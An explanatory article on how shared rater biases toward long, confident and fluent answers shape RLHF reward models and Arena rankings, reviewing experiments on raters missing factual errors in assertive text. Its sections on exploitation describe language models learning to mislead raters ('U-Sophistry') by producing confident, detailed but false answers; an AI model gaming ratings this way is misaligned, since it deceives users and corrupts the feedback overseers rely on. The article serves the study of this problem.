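# Shared human rater biases towards long, confident and fluent AI answers, and whether diverse raters correct them

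## How do human ratings train AI systems, and what is a shared rater bias?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model prompted for the president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. To turn such a model into a usable assistant, developers show its answers to people called raters, ask which ones they prefer, and train the model further on those preferences. Some raters are paid contractors, and others are ordinary users who click on one of two answers in a chat window. Raters also help rank finished models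 on public sites such as Arena, where visitors compare anonymous answers side by side.

Raters may reward qualities other than accuracy, notably length, fluency and assertiveness (how confidently an answer is worded, whether or not it is correct). If only a few raters do this, the others can outvote them. If most do, a larger panel will not help, and whether a more varied panel helps depends on how widespread the tendency is.

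Suppose a user asks which country first gave women the vote in national elections. One answer reads, in full, "I think it was New Zealand, in 1893." The other argues over three paragraphs that Finland was the first, adding that its parliament adopted universal suffrage in 1906 and that nineteen women won seats the following year. The short, hedged answer is correct, and the long, confident one is wrong even though its supporting details are true.

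### From a choice to a training signal

Preference data are records of which answer raters chose, or how they scored each one. Developers mostly collect choices. Some forms also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that projects using the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to A or B before training. A strong preference is then recorded the same way as a slight one.

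*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known method for training AI systems with human ratings, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave up to 36 pairs of answers per prompt. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how raters would score a new answer. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

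A reward model gives every answer a number, and a formula links the numbers to choices. It is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to a paper of 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same question. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap moves it closer to 0 or 1. Fitting adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 70 of 100 raters comparing the two answers about the vote pick Finland, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85, in favour of Finland, since 1/(1 + e^−0.85) is about 0.70. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook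 on the theory of deep learning, points out that using the formula does not imply that human values really are a single number. The score reflects whatever the raters were responding to, which in this example led most of them to pick a false answer.

In the final stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model pushed too hard towards high scores can end up with answers that score well but are not good. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, under this penalty, the ideal trained model gives an answer y with probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty.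 Suppose that the starting model gave the Finland answer and the New Zealand answer equally often, and no others. With β = 1, the trained model gives the Finland answer 70% of the time, which matches the split among raters. With β = 0.2, it does so nearly 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the calculation shows how a moderate preference among raters can become a nearly uniform one in the model.

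If training ties an answer's probability to its score, an implied score can also be calculated from how much likelier the answer has become than it was in the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of the same name, which puts these implied scores into the pairwise formula and adjusts the language model itself until it predicts the raters' choices. This method needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, but it still learns from the raters, so seventy choices for Finland pull the language model towards Finland with either method.

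Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of the training that follows the first stage. The other parts include reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics, and training on preference data generated by other AI models. He adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and says its main effect is on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. A rater's taste for length or confidence would probably have most of its effect there too.

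### Why ratings depart from the truth, and from each other

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and a cultural context, not as a record of facts. A rater may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. When 70 raters choose Finland and 30 choose New Zealand, the split may have several quite different causes.

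Raters make individual errors when they click the wrong button, misread 1893 as 1993, or get tired. These errors differ from rater to rater and can favor either answer, so they tend to cancel out in an average. Such errors are common. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed among themselves on only about 60% of comparisons between four texts, where guessing would give 25%.

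Other raters disagree because they want different things. A schoolteacher may value the background on Finland's parliament, while someone settling a bet wants one line. Neither is wrong, and averaging their ratings may produce a compromise that suits nobody. Some of the disagreement comes from wording. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They suggest that models might adapt to the individual where values truly differ, and that developers should clarify the instructions where raters have only read the word differently.

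A shared rater bias is an error in judgment that pushes most raters the same way, so averaging their ratings does not remove it. If most people take three assured paragraphs as a sign that the writer knows the subject, most raters will lean towards an answer written that way, and so will the next hundred. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that errors average out as data accumulate if they are independent and centred on the right answer, whereas a persistent shift in one direction remains. The paper suggests that the stress of annotation work could cause such a shift. This is a hypothesis that the paper does not test with an experiment, but the statistical point does not depend on it.

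Two common checks on data quality, agreement between raters and consistency within each rater's answers, do little to detect shared bias. Raters who share a bias agree with each other more, so a project that discards dissenting raters may well discard the minority who were right. Consistency is the main tool that Ghafouri and colleagues propose. They argue that people often have no settled preference and form one on the spot from whatever is salient, and that asking the same thing twice, or in different words, will expose this. Such a check should catch careless or arbitrary answers, but it won't catch a rater who prefers the longer answer every time.

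"Shared bias" should cover only cases where something other than the ratings determines the right answer. The vote question is one, since a rater who wanted the correct answer and chose Finland made a mistake by their own standard. For many other requests, a liking for full, confident answers is a preference like any other, and calling it a bias assumes what has to be shown. A letter of condolence, for example, has no external standard of correctness, and Lambert argues that style affects how well people take information in. Because it requires an outside standard, shared bias is harder to measure than disagreement, which anyone can count from the ratings alone.

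### Why raters lean on what they can see

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik and his colleague Fritz Heider, is a framework for judgments of this kind. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a person judging something they cannot observe directly, called the criterion, from cues they can observe, as one infers tomorrow's weather from today's temperature. Each cue has a validity, meaning how strongly it is related to the criterion, and a utilisation, meaning how heavily the person relies on it. Accuracy is the correlation between judgment and criterion, and it falls when the person's reliance on the cues does not match their validity.

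Kenneth Hammond applied the model to professional judgment in 1955. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes his study, in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47. Some clinicians relied on cues that had no validity, and others neglected cues that did. Yet the best weighted sum of the four most valid cues correlated with the IQ scores at only 0.48, so the typical clinician was already close to the best result possible with those cues. The median rose to 0.64 when the clinicians had better information, in the form of a transcript of what the patients had said.

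For a rater of AI answers, the criterion is factual accuracy, and the cues include length, tone, specific dates, tidy layout and whether the answer includes "I think". Unlike the clinicians, the rater could often look the criterion up, but this takes time, and more of it for longer answers. The New Zealand answer contains one claim to check. The Finland answer contains several, and a conscientious rater who looks up 1906 or the nineteen women will find that they are correct and may stop there. The rater notices the answer's length and tone without any effort. Relying on these cues is understandable, because a human writer who can supply three paragraphs of accurate detail probably does know more than one who cannot, and a rater with a hundred comparisons to get through has to save time somewhere.

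Hammond also fitted a weighted sum of cues to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation was 0.85, so the formula reproduced the clinicians' judgments very well, including any errors. Developers similarly fit a reward model to raters' judgments, not to the criterion. A reward model that predicts raters perfectly will therefore weight length and confidence as the raters do, whether or not those cues are valid.

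### Exploitation without intent

The language model is then trained to raise its scores from the reward model, and cues such as length and confidence can lose whatever value they had as signs of a good answer. A human writer usually needs knowledge to produce confident detail, but a language model can produce it without that knowledge. If longer, more assured answers score higher, training makes them more frequent, whether or not the model is right.

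This can happen without any intention to deceive. The training algorithm compares scores and raises the probability of answers that scored well, and its calculation includes neither the truth nor what the rater believes. Suppose the model sometimes gives the Finland answer and sometimes the New Zealand answer. If the reward model scores the Finland answer higher, that answer becomes more common. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned in 2019 that this kind of training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) calls the outcome "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended by model developers". Whether some AI systems also deceive on purpose is a separate question.

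### What a diversity-based safeguard assumes

An obvious response is a diversity-based safeguard, which relies on raters of different backgrounds to catch what any one group would miss. Ouyang and colleagues took a step in this direction by screening their contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, although being sensitive to a group's preferences is not the same as belonging to that group. They also acknowledged that their models reflect the stated preferences of a particular set of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers.

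A diverse panel of raters can represent people's values by including people who hold them, but it can catch factual errors only if the raters' own errors also differ. Error correlation measures how strongly raters' errors coincide, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Using diverse raters to catch factual errors assumes that this correlation is low across groups.

A panel from five countries might rate the two answers about the vote. If one of the countries is New Zealand, its raters may well have learned the date at school and so spot the error at once. If none of the five countries teaches the date, all the raters will rely on the cues, and diversity will help only if people in different countries read those cues differently. If a confident tone suggests knowledge in all five, the panel will choose Finland, as a panel from a single country would, and its agreement will make the wrong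 answer look confirmed.

Including New Zealanders among the raters is not enough. Under a majority vote, one informed group in five is outvoted by four that share a mistake, and its dissent only slightly narrows the gap in Finland's favour that the reward model learns. The safeguard therefore also depends on a method for combining ratings that lets a minority that has spotted an error change the result.

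## Do raters miss factual errors in confidently written answers?

A panel can act on an error only if at least one of its members notices it. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) were the first to test directly how well raters notice errors and whether assertive wording makes them worse at it. Their raters gave factual errors little weight in overall scores and missed most of the errors the researchers found, especially in assertive answers. Most later experiments also found that people trust a confident tone, though the newest did not. In several of these experiments, people accepted wrong answers even without a confident tone.

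### How much an overall score reflects factual errors

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts that summarised a news article, described a product from its specification, or answered a how-to question. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were reference answers that came with the tasks. One group of raters marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, inconsistency with the request (such as a summary that changes what the article reported), self-contradiction, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The two groups produced 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

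Keeping the groups apart mattered because raters who had just worked through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Ordinary preference data usually come from people who haven't seen such a list.

The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts each text's score from a weighted sum of its errors and sets an error's weight to zero if it adds little to the prediction. Each weight is the expected drop in the score when that error is present. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, and factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four were also the rarest errors (harmful content hardly occurred), so we can conclude little from their zero weights.

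The small weight for factual errors may mean that raters notice false statements but don't mind them much, or that they don't notice them. The regression cannot separate these explanations, because the errors were marked by other raters, who could have missed some too. Those raters also agreed less about factual errors than about anything else they marked. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Unreliable marks predict scores less well, so part of the gap between the weights may come from the marking and not from raters' priorities.

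As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored these texts lower more than 97% of the time, so they were reading. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression early and that this influences how they judge particular errors.

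### Cautious and assertive versions

If a poor impression can make raters see errors that are not there, a good impression may make them miss real ones. To test this, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions that changed the style of their answers. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if the model knew the topic very well. Another was to respond with caution and uncertainty, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more were to use simple or complex language, and a fifth set of answers had no added instruction. The models produced 1,500 texts in total. Separate groups of raters marked errors, gave overall scores, and rated how assertive and complex each text was, producing 7,200 annotations.

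Style instructions can also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rate. They left out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. The table shows the share of the remaining texts that contained a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Marked by raters | Found by Hosking and colleagues |
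|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters marked too few factual errors in every row, and they put the first three rows in the wrong order. They rated assertive texts the most accurate and cautious texts the least, while the researchers found the reverse. Raters marked errors in assertive texts at less than a tenth of the rate the researchers found, compared with more than half for cautious texts. They also missed more inconsistency in assertive texts, where they marked 2.6% and the researchers found 19.3%, than in cautious texts, where they marked 8.5% and the researchers found 14.6%. Complex language did not significantly change how many factual errors raters marked.

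The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they were not meant to judge by tone. But the task paid 60 pence per pair of texts, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. If that rate held for this task, the typical rater spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in each of two texts. Some raters may also have caught errors that the results don't show. In the first experiment, the most common of four verdicts decided whether a text counted as containing an error, and the second used a similar setup, so a single rater who caught a false claim by looking it up would have had little effect on the figures in the table.

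The percentages in the researchers' column are imprecise because the 300 examples are spread over five styles, or about 60 each, so each percentage is based on only about six to fifteen faulty texts. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to explain that easily, but the researchers who produced the higher figure had also proposed the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their checks are not strictly unbiased.

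Across all the texts, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues warn that the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may strike people as more assertive. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and a text that had convinced them would score well whatever its tone. The experimental comparison is better evidence. The assertive instruction raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious one produced the lowest scores. However, the cautious instruction made some answers actually worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it knew little about the subject, described ordinary gin, and suggested asking a friend, so raters were right to mark that answer down.

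All the raters were native English speakers recruited through one platform, Prolific, and the models date from 2023. One of them, Llama 2 13B Chat, was trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, and it was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, because the two models also differed in other ways. They also suggest, based on Command 52B, that a model can earn good ratings with a humbler tone.

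### Why a sure tone persuades

The confidence heuristic is psychologists' term for taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. It often works between people because being confidently wrong has consequences. A surgeon who insists on something false risks a lawsuit, a mechanic risks losing a customer, and a friend risks a reputation for talking nonsense. They therefore have a reason to hedge when they are unsure, so their confidence is some evidence of knowledge.

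A small calculation shows how much depends on getting caught. Suppose an adviser gains 1 point when a listener accepts a confident claim, loses 4 points if the claim turns out to be false, and gets nothing for a hedged one. If every false claim comes to light, confidence pays only when the adviser's chance p of being right exceeds 4(1 − p), which means when p is above 0.8. A listener who understands the stakes can then take a confident tone to mean "at least 80% likely". Now suppose that only a fraction d of false claims comes to light, and that the rest earn the point as if they were true. The expected payoff from speaking confidently becomes

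$$p + (1 - p)(1 - 5d)$$

If d is below one fifth, this is positive for every value of p, including zero. Even someone who is certain to be wrong then benefits from sounding confident, so the listener learns nothing from their confidence.

In a study by Hosking and colleagues, raters marked factual errors in assertive texts less than a tenth as often as the researchers themselves did. A language model has no reputation to lose with a rater who sees one anonymous answer and moves on. In training, a reward model scores its answers, and that score includes a penalty for a false claim only if raters noticed the error and cared about it. The rater usually has nothing at stake either, since the job pays the same whether or not the chosen answer was true.

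In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023 on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 differently worded prompts, most of which asked for an expression of certainty. Answers with a phrase such as "I'm certain" were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a hedge and the 25% expected from guessing. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, but a reader who trusted "I'm certain" as they normally would from a person would have been wrong almost half the time.

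### What happens when an answer contains a hedge

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to confident wording. Twenty-five participants each played a trivia game of 106 questions about the capitals of countries, chosen so that few people would know the answers, with help from an AI agent named Marvin. They saw only the question and the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, or when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

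Readers also take plain statements as confident ones, so a model can benefit from the confidence heuristic without explicitly expressing certainty. This inference is natural because most people state flatly only what they believe they know, but models rarely hedge unless prompted to. In practice, raters distinguish answers that admit doubt from all the others. Zhou and colleagues also examined the preference data that developers use in training and found that raters were biased against answers expressing uncertainty.

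In further versions of the game, participants saw Marvin's full answers, gained a point for relying on a right one, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and learned the result after each round. The researchers made Marvin confidently wrong in five of the first 20 rounds, then matched its wording to its accuracy for the remaining 30. These participants scored lower than those whose Marvin had been reliable throughout, even after its wording became trustworthy. With feedback and points at stake, people stopped automatically trusting confident answers, but they then had trouble using confidence as a guide when it was informative again. Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers dropped the worst-scoring fifth to remove people who were not trying.

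Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a larger, preregistered test of hedging. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions, and all could consult any other source. In one condition, the AI's answers never expressed doubt. In another, half of them opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a third, the hedge was impersonal, like "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

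The experimenters attached the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. Even so, people shown first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggests that they did better because they relied less on the system when it was wrong, although considerable overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Readers who see no hedge in ordinary use are in the same position as the group that saw none, which accepted more wrong answers than the group shown first-person hedges.

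Both experiments measured whether people accept an answer, whereas Hosking and colleagues measured how people rate it. The link between accepting and rating is indirect but fairly strong, since a rater who believes a false claim has no reason to mark the answer down for it.

Length, like a confident tone, can lead people to trust an answer more than they should. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 native English speakers in the United States to estimate the probability that an AI system's answer was correct, judging only from its explanation. The answers came from models of the GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o generations. In one set of experiments, the researchers varied how sure the model said it was ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and whether its explanation was long, short or missing. Long explanations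 had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Surer wording strongly raised people's confidence in the answer for every model and type of question. Longer explanations also raised it.

The models' explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. People scored 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities, which users never see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. When the explanations varied in length, longer ones made people more confident but no better at judging the answers. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of certainty, a difference the researchers do not regard as real.

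One possible remedy is to word each answer as confidently as the model's internal probability warrants. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match that probability. People's estimates were then closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants followed the system in 82% of cases, and when they departed from it they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the system on the same questions. Raters can learn from an accurate hedge that an answer is doubtful, but not what the right answer is. When a rater compares two contradictory answers, though, a hedge could push the choice towards the wrong one, as it would with "I think it was New Zealand".

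### Wrong answers that need no assertive tone

People also accept errors in answers that nobody has altered to sound more convincing. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a 2020 model, answer 150 medical questions that people had put to doctors on an online health platform. Four physicians rated the accuracy of 44% of the AI answers as low. The researchers then showed members of the public a mixture of doctors' and AI answers without naming the source. A group of 96 participants accepted low-accuracy AI answers as valid 87% of the time, compared with 81% for doctors' answers and 95% for high-accuracy AI answers. Trust followed the same order, at 4.06, 3.85 and 4.26 on a five-point scale, though the differences between low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers were within the range of chance.

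The answers did not differ significantly in average length (40 to 47 words) or in how positive their wording was. Participants reported understanding the AI answers better than the doctors' answers, which were often abrupt and badly typed. Lay readers failed to notice the errors, but the experiment did not vary assertiveness, so it does not show that tone was the reason.

The study's standard of accuracy also has a weakness. An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the four physicians marked it "Maybe" or worse, so not every such answer was false. The physicians also knew that an AI system had written the answers. In the study's follow-up, three of the four rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate than doctors' answers, while six other physicians, who did not know the sources, found no significant difference. Distrust of AI may have lowered some of the original ratings, in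 which case the public was less mistaken than the paper's title suggests.

The clearest measure of this failure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept as right. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an AI system's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with it 78.2% of the time when it was wrong and 67.2% of the time when it was right. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them. But the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers were often ones people already found plausible. The researchers attribute the result to this choice and do not expect it to hold generally.

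Most experiments in this area rely to some degree on questions that people are unlikely to be able to answer. Zhou and colleagues picked the most obscure capitals, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure. Such choices isolate the effect of wording because they stop people from using what they know, but they also make the reported rates a poor guide to everyday questions, where more readers would know the answer.

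Arguments for wrong answers can sway people even on common-sense questions, where everyone has some expertise. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 judgments of how plausible answers to everyday questions were, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers without any argument attached. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, argued for a wrong answer, the answer's average rating rose by 0.47 on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other.

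An argument in favour of a right answer lowered its rating by 0.26 and 0.44 points on the two sets. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending an obvious answer as "plausible" makes it seem less than certain. Right answers still scored well above wrong ones. On the first set they averaged 3.84 against 2.81, though the gap had shrunk from about 1.8 points to about 1.0. Showing arguments for and against together removed most of the gain for wrong answers but still lowered the ratings of right ones by 0.75 and 0.65 points.

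Even on questions people can answer unaided, a fluent argument can therefore weaken their judgment without reversing it. This is somewhat reassuring for the rating of everyday requests, but less so for questions on unfamiliar subjects, such as Finnish history. When people are wrong, they may not suspect it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who checked claims using AI explanations or retrieved passages reported an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in their mistaken verdicts.

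### Choosing an answer known to be false

The low weight of factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' regression could also mean that raters notice errors but do not much care about them. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested this possibility in *Fool Me, Fool Me* by asking participants which of two ChatGPT replies they preferred. Both replies were to a question about an event too recent for the model to know. In one, ChatGPT admitted that it might not know. In the other, it gave a confident answer, and the instructions stated that this answer was false.

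Seventy-one people made five choices each and preferred the false answer 69.6% of the time. In a second version, participants also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true, and waited 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still preferred the false answer 68.25% of the time. In 85% of those cases they judged the sentence correctly, which suggests that most people knew the answer was false.

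In two related experiments, true statements in ChatGPT's replies were bolded and underlined, and false ones were greyed and crossed out. Participants preferred the same reply without the marks in 60.1% of cases, but only 51% when they had to check a sentence afterwards. The same requirement did little to make replies that admitted ignorance more popular.

These choices conflicted with the participants' stated views. They rated accuracy as more important than confidence and commented that admitting ignorance increased their trust in ChatGPT. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to the gap between what people intend to eat and what they eat. Another explanation is that participants had little at stake. They earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work and had no use for the answer, so they may have picked the reply that looked more like an answer. The reported significance is also too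 strong, because the test treated each person's five choices as if they came from five different people. Even so, raters of preference data often also work quickly on questions that are not their own. More careful checking would not fix the part of the problem that comes from preference.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

None of the experiments described so far used a model from 2025 or 2026, and current models make far fewer mistakes on similar questions. The newest test of tone points to a weaker effect. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 75 of whom answered in German. Each participant judged 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a feverish child. The advice was either accurate or inaccurate, and an AI system had worded it either confidently or tentatively.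 Inaccurate advice lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale, but tone made little difference.

However, between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the case, rated inaccurate advice as accurate. The advice that misled the most people was tentative, attributing a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration". Only 11% accepted the flat assertion that heartburn is never dangerous. People may accept a modest false claim more easily than a sweeping one, whose confidence can make them doubt it.

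The survey does not overturn the earlier findings, because its participants barely noticed the difference in tone and rated the tentative chatbots as confident too. All five inaccurate answers received lower confidence scores than any of the ten accurate ones, however the AI system had worded them. Participants seem to have rated advice as more confident when they believed it. That would support the doubt about the correlation of 0.68 in Hosking and colleagues' data, where rated assertiveness may partly have been an effect of quality.

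The survey also had design weaknesses, which Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge. It did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, it showed the cases in a fixed order, and the researchers judged accuracy themselves without a clinician's check. The survey was also small, and participants reported what they would do in imagined situations.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), another experiment, compared ways of displaying an AI system's uncertainty and found that they do not always make people more careful. Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the system more but did not help them detect errors. When uncertainty was marked on the relations between statements, people followed links or searched the web less often and reported relying more on the system, although they did not agree with it more often. One plausible reason is that readers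 take detailed marks as a sign that someone has already checked the answer, so unmarked claims seem approved. The same logic applies to the plain statements in Zhou and colleagues' game.

The size of the effect is even harder to measure outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, cites controlled experiments showing that wording, sources and citations can change how much people rely on an answer. It adds that conversation records include what users write next but reveal little of what they believe or later decide.

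It is therefore unclear whether the effect has shrunk. Better models could reduce the harm from misplaced trust by being wrong less often. They could also make the remaining errors harder to catch, since a rater who has found the last fifty answers correct has less reason to look up the next one. Repeating Hosking and colleagues' second experiment with current models and independent fact-checkers would show which of these matters more. It would need many more texts than the original, because errors are now rarer and a sample of 60 might contain almost none.

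## How much do length, formatting and fluency raise ratings, and when is that a mistake?

The experiments on tone involved a few hundred people at most. Far more judgments come from public arenas, which are websites where anyone can put a request to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. Arena (2026), the best known, reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. In arena votes, length and layout are correlated with winning strongly enough to change the order of the rankings. Voters don't record whether an answer is true, so the votes can't show how often people choose a false one.

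### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

On Arena (formerly LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a request, reads two answers side by side, and votes before the site reveals which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from swaying the vote, but visitors still see how each answer looks. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models, but it gives each model a single strength, written β, instead of scoring each answer. It publishes these strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a model 40 points ahead of another wins only about 56% of their contests.

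A model's strength reflects everything that wins it votes. The researchers behind LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) imagined one model that is accurate but terse, and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, well-formatted answers. A single score could put either of them on top without showing why. Their remedy, "style control", adds four features to the formula: the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The probability that A beats B becomes

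$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

For each feature, z measures how much more of it A's answer has than B's, and the coefficient γ measures how much that difference affects votes. The fit estimates the γs and βs together from the same votes, so β measures the model's strength after adjusting for style.

LMSYS calculated each gap as a proportion, (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), where f is the amount of the feature in each answer, and then normalised it. A difference of 20 tokens gives a gap of 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. In the example about votes for women, a 150-word answer would have a gap of about 0.9 over the eight-word one, close to the maximum of 1.

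The fitted coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalisation puts each gap in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's wins about 56% of the time, which equals a lead of about 43 points on Arena's published scale. An answer with the same advantage in lists wins about 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text, presumably because longer answers also have more formatting, so the formatting terms included part of the length effect.

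An advantage of this size matters little in a single contest, but it can move a model many places in the ranking because many models have nearly equal scores. Five models shared sixth place in the ordinary ranking of August 2024. The table shows how style control separated them and includes two other models for comparison.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
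|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus much more than controlling for length did, which suggests that it had lost votes because of its plain layout. In a separate ranking for hard requests, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh. The top model stayed first in both rankings, so its lead did not come from style.

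LMSYS describes the analysis as observational. Because the formula gives each model its own strength, the length coefficient mostly reflects what happens when a model writes more than it usually does. LMSYS gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could make an answer both longer and better. In that case, style control would wrongly remove credit for the better answer.

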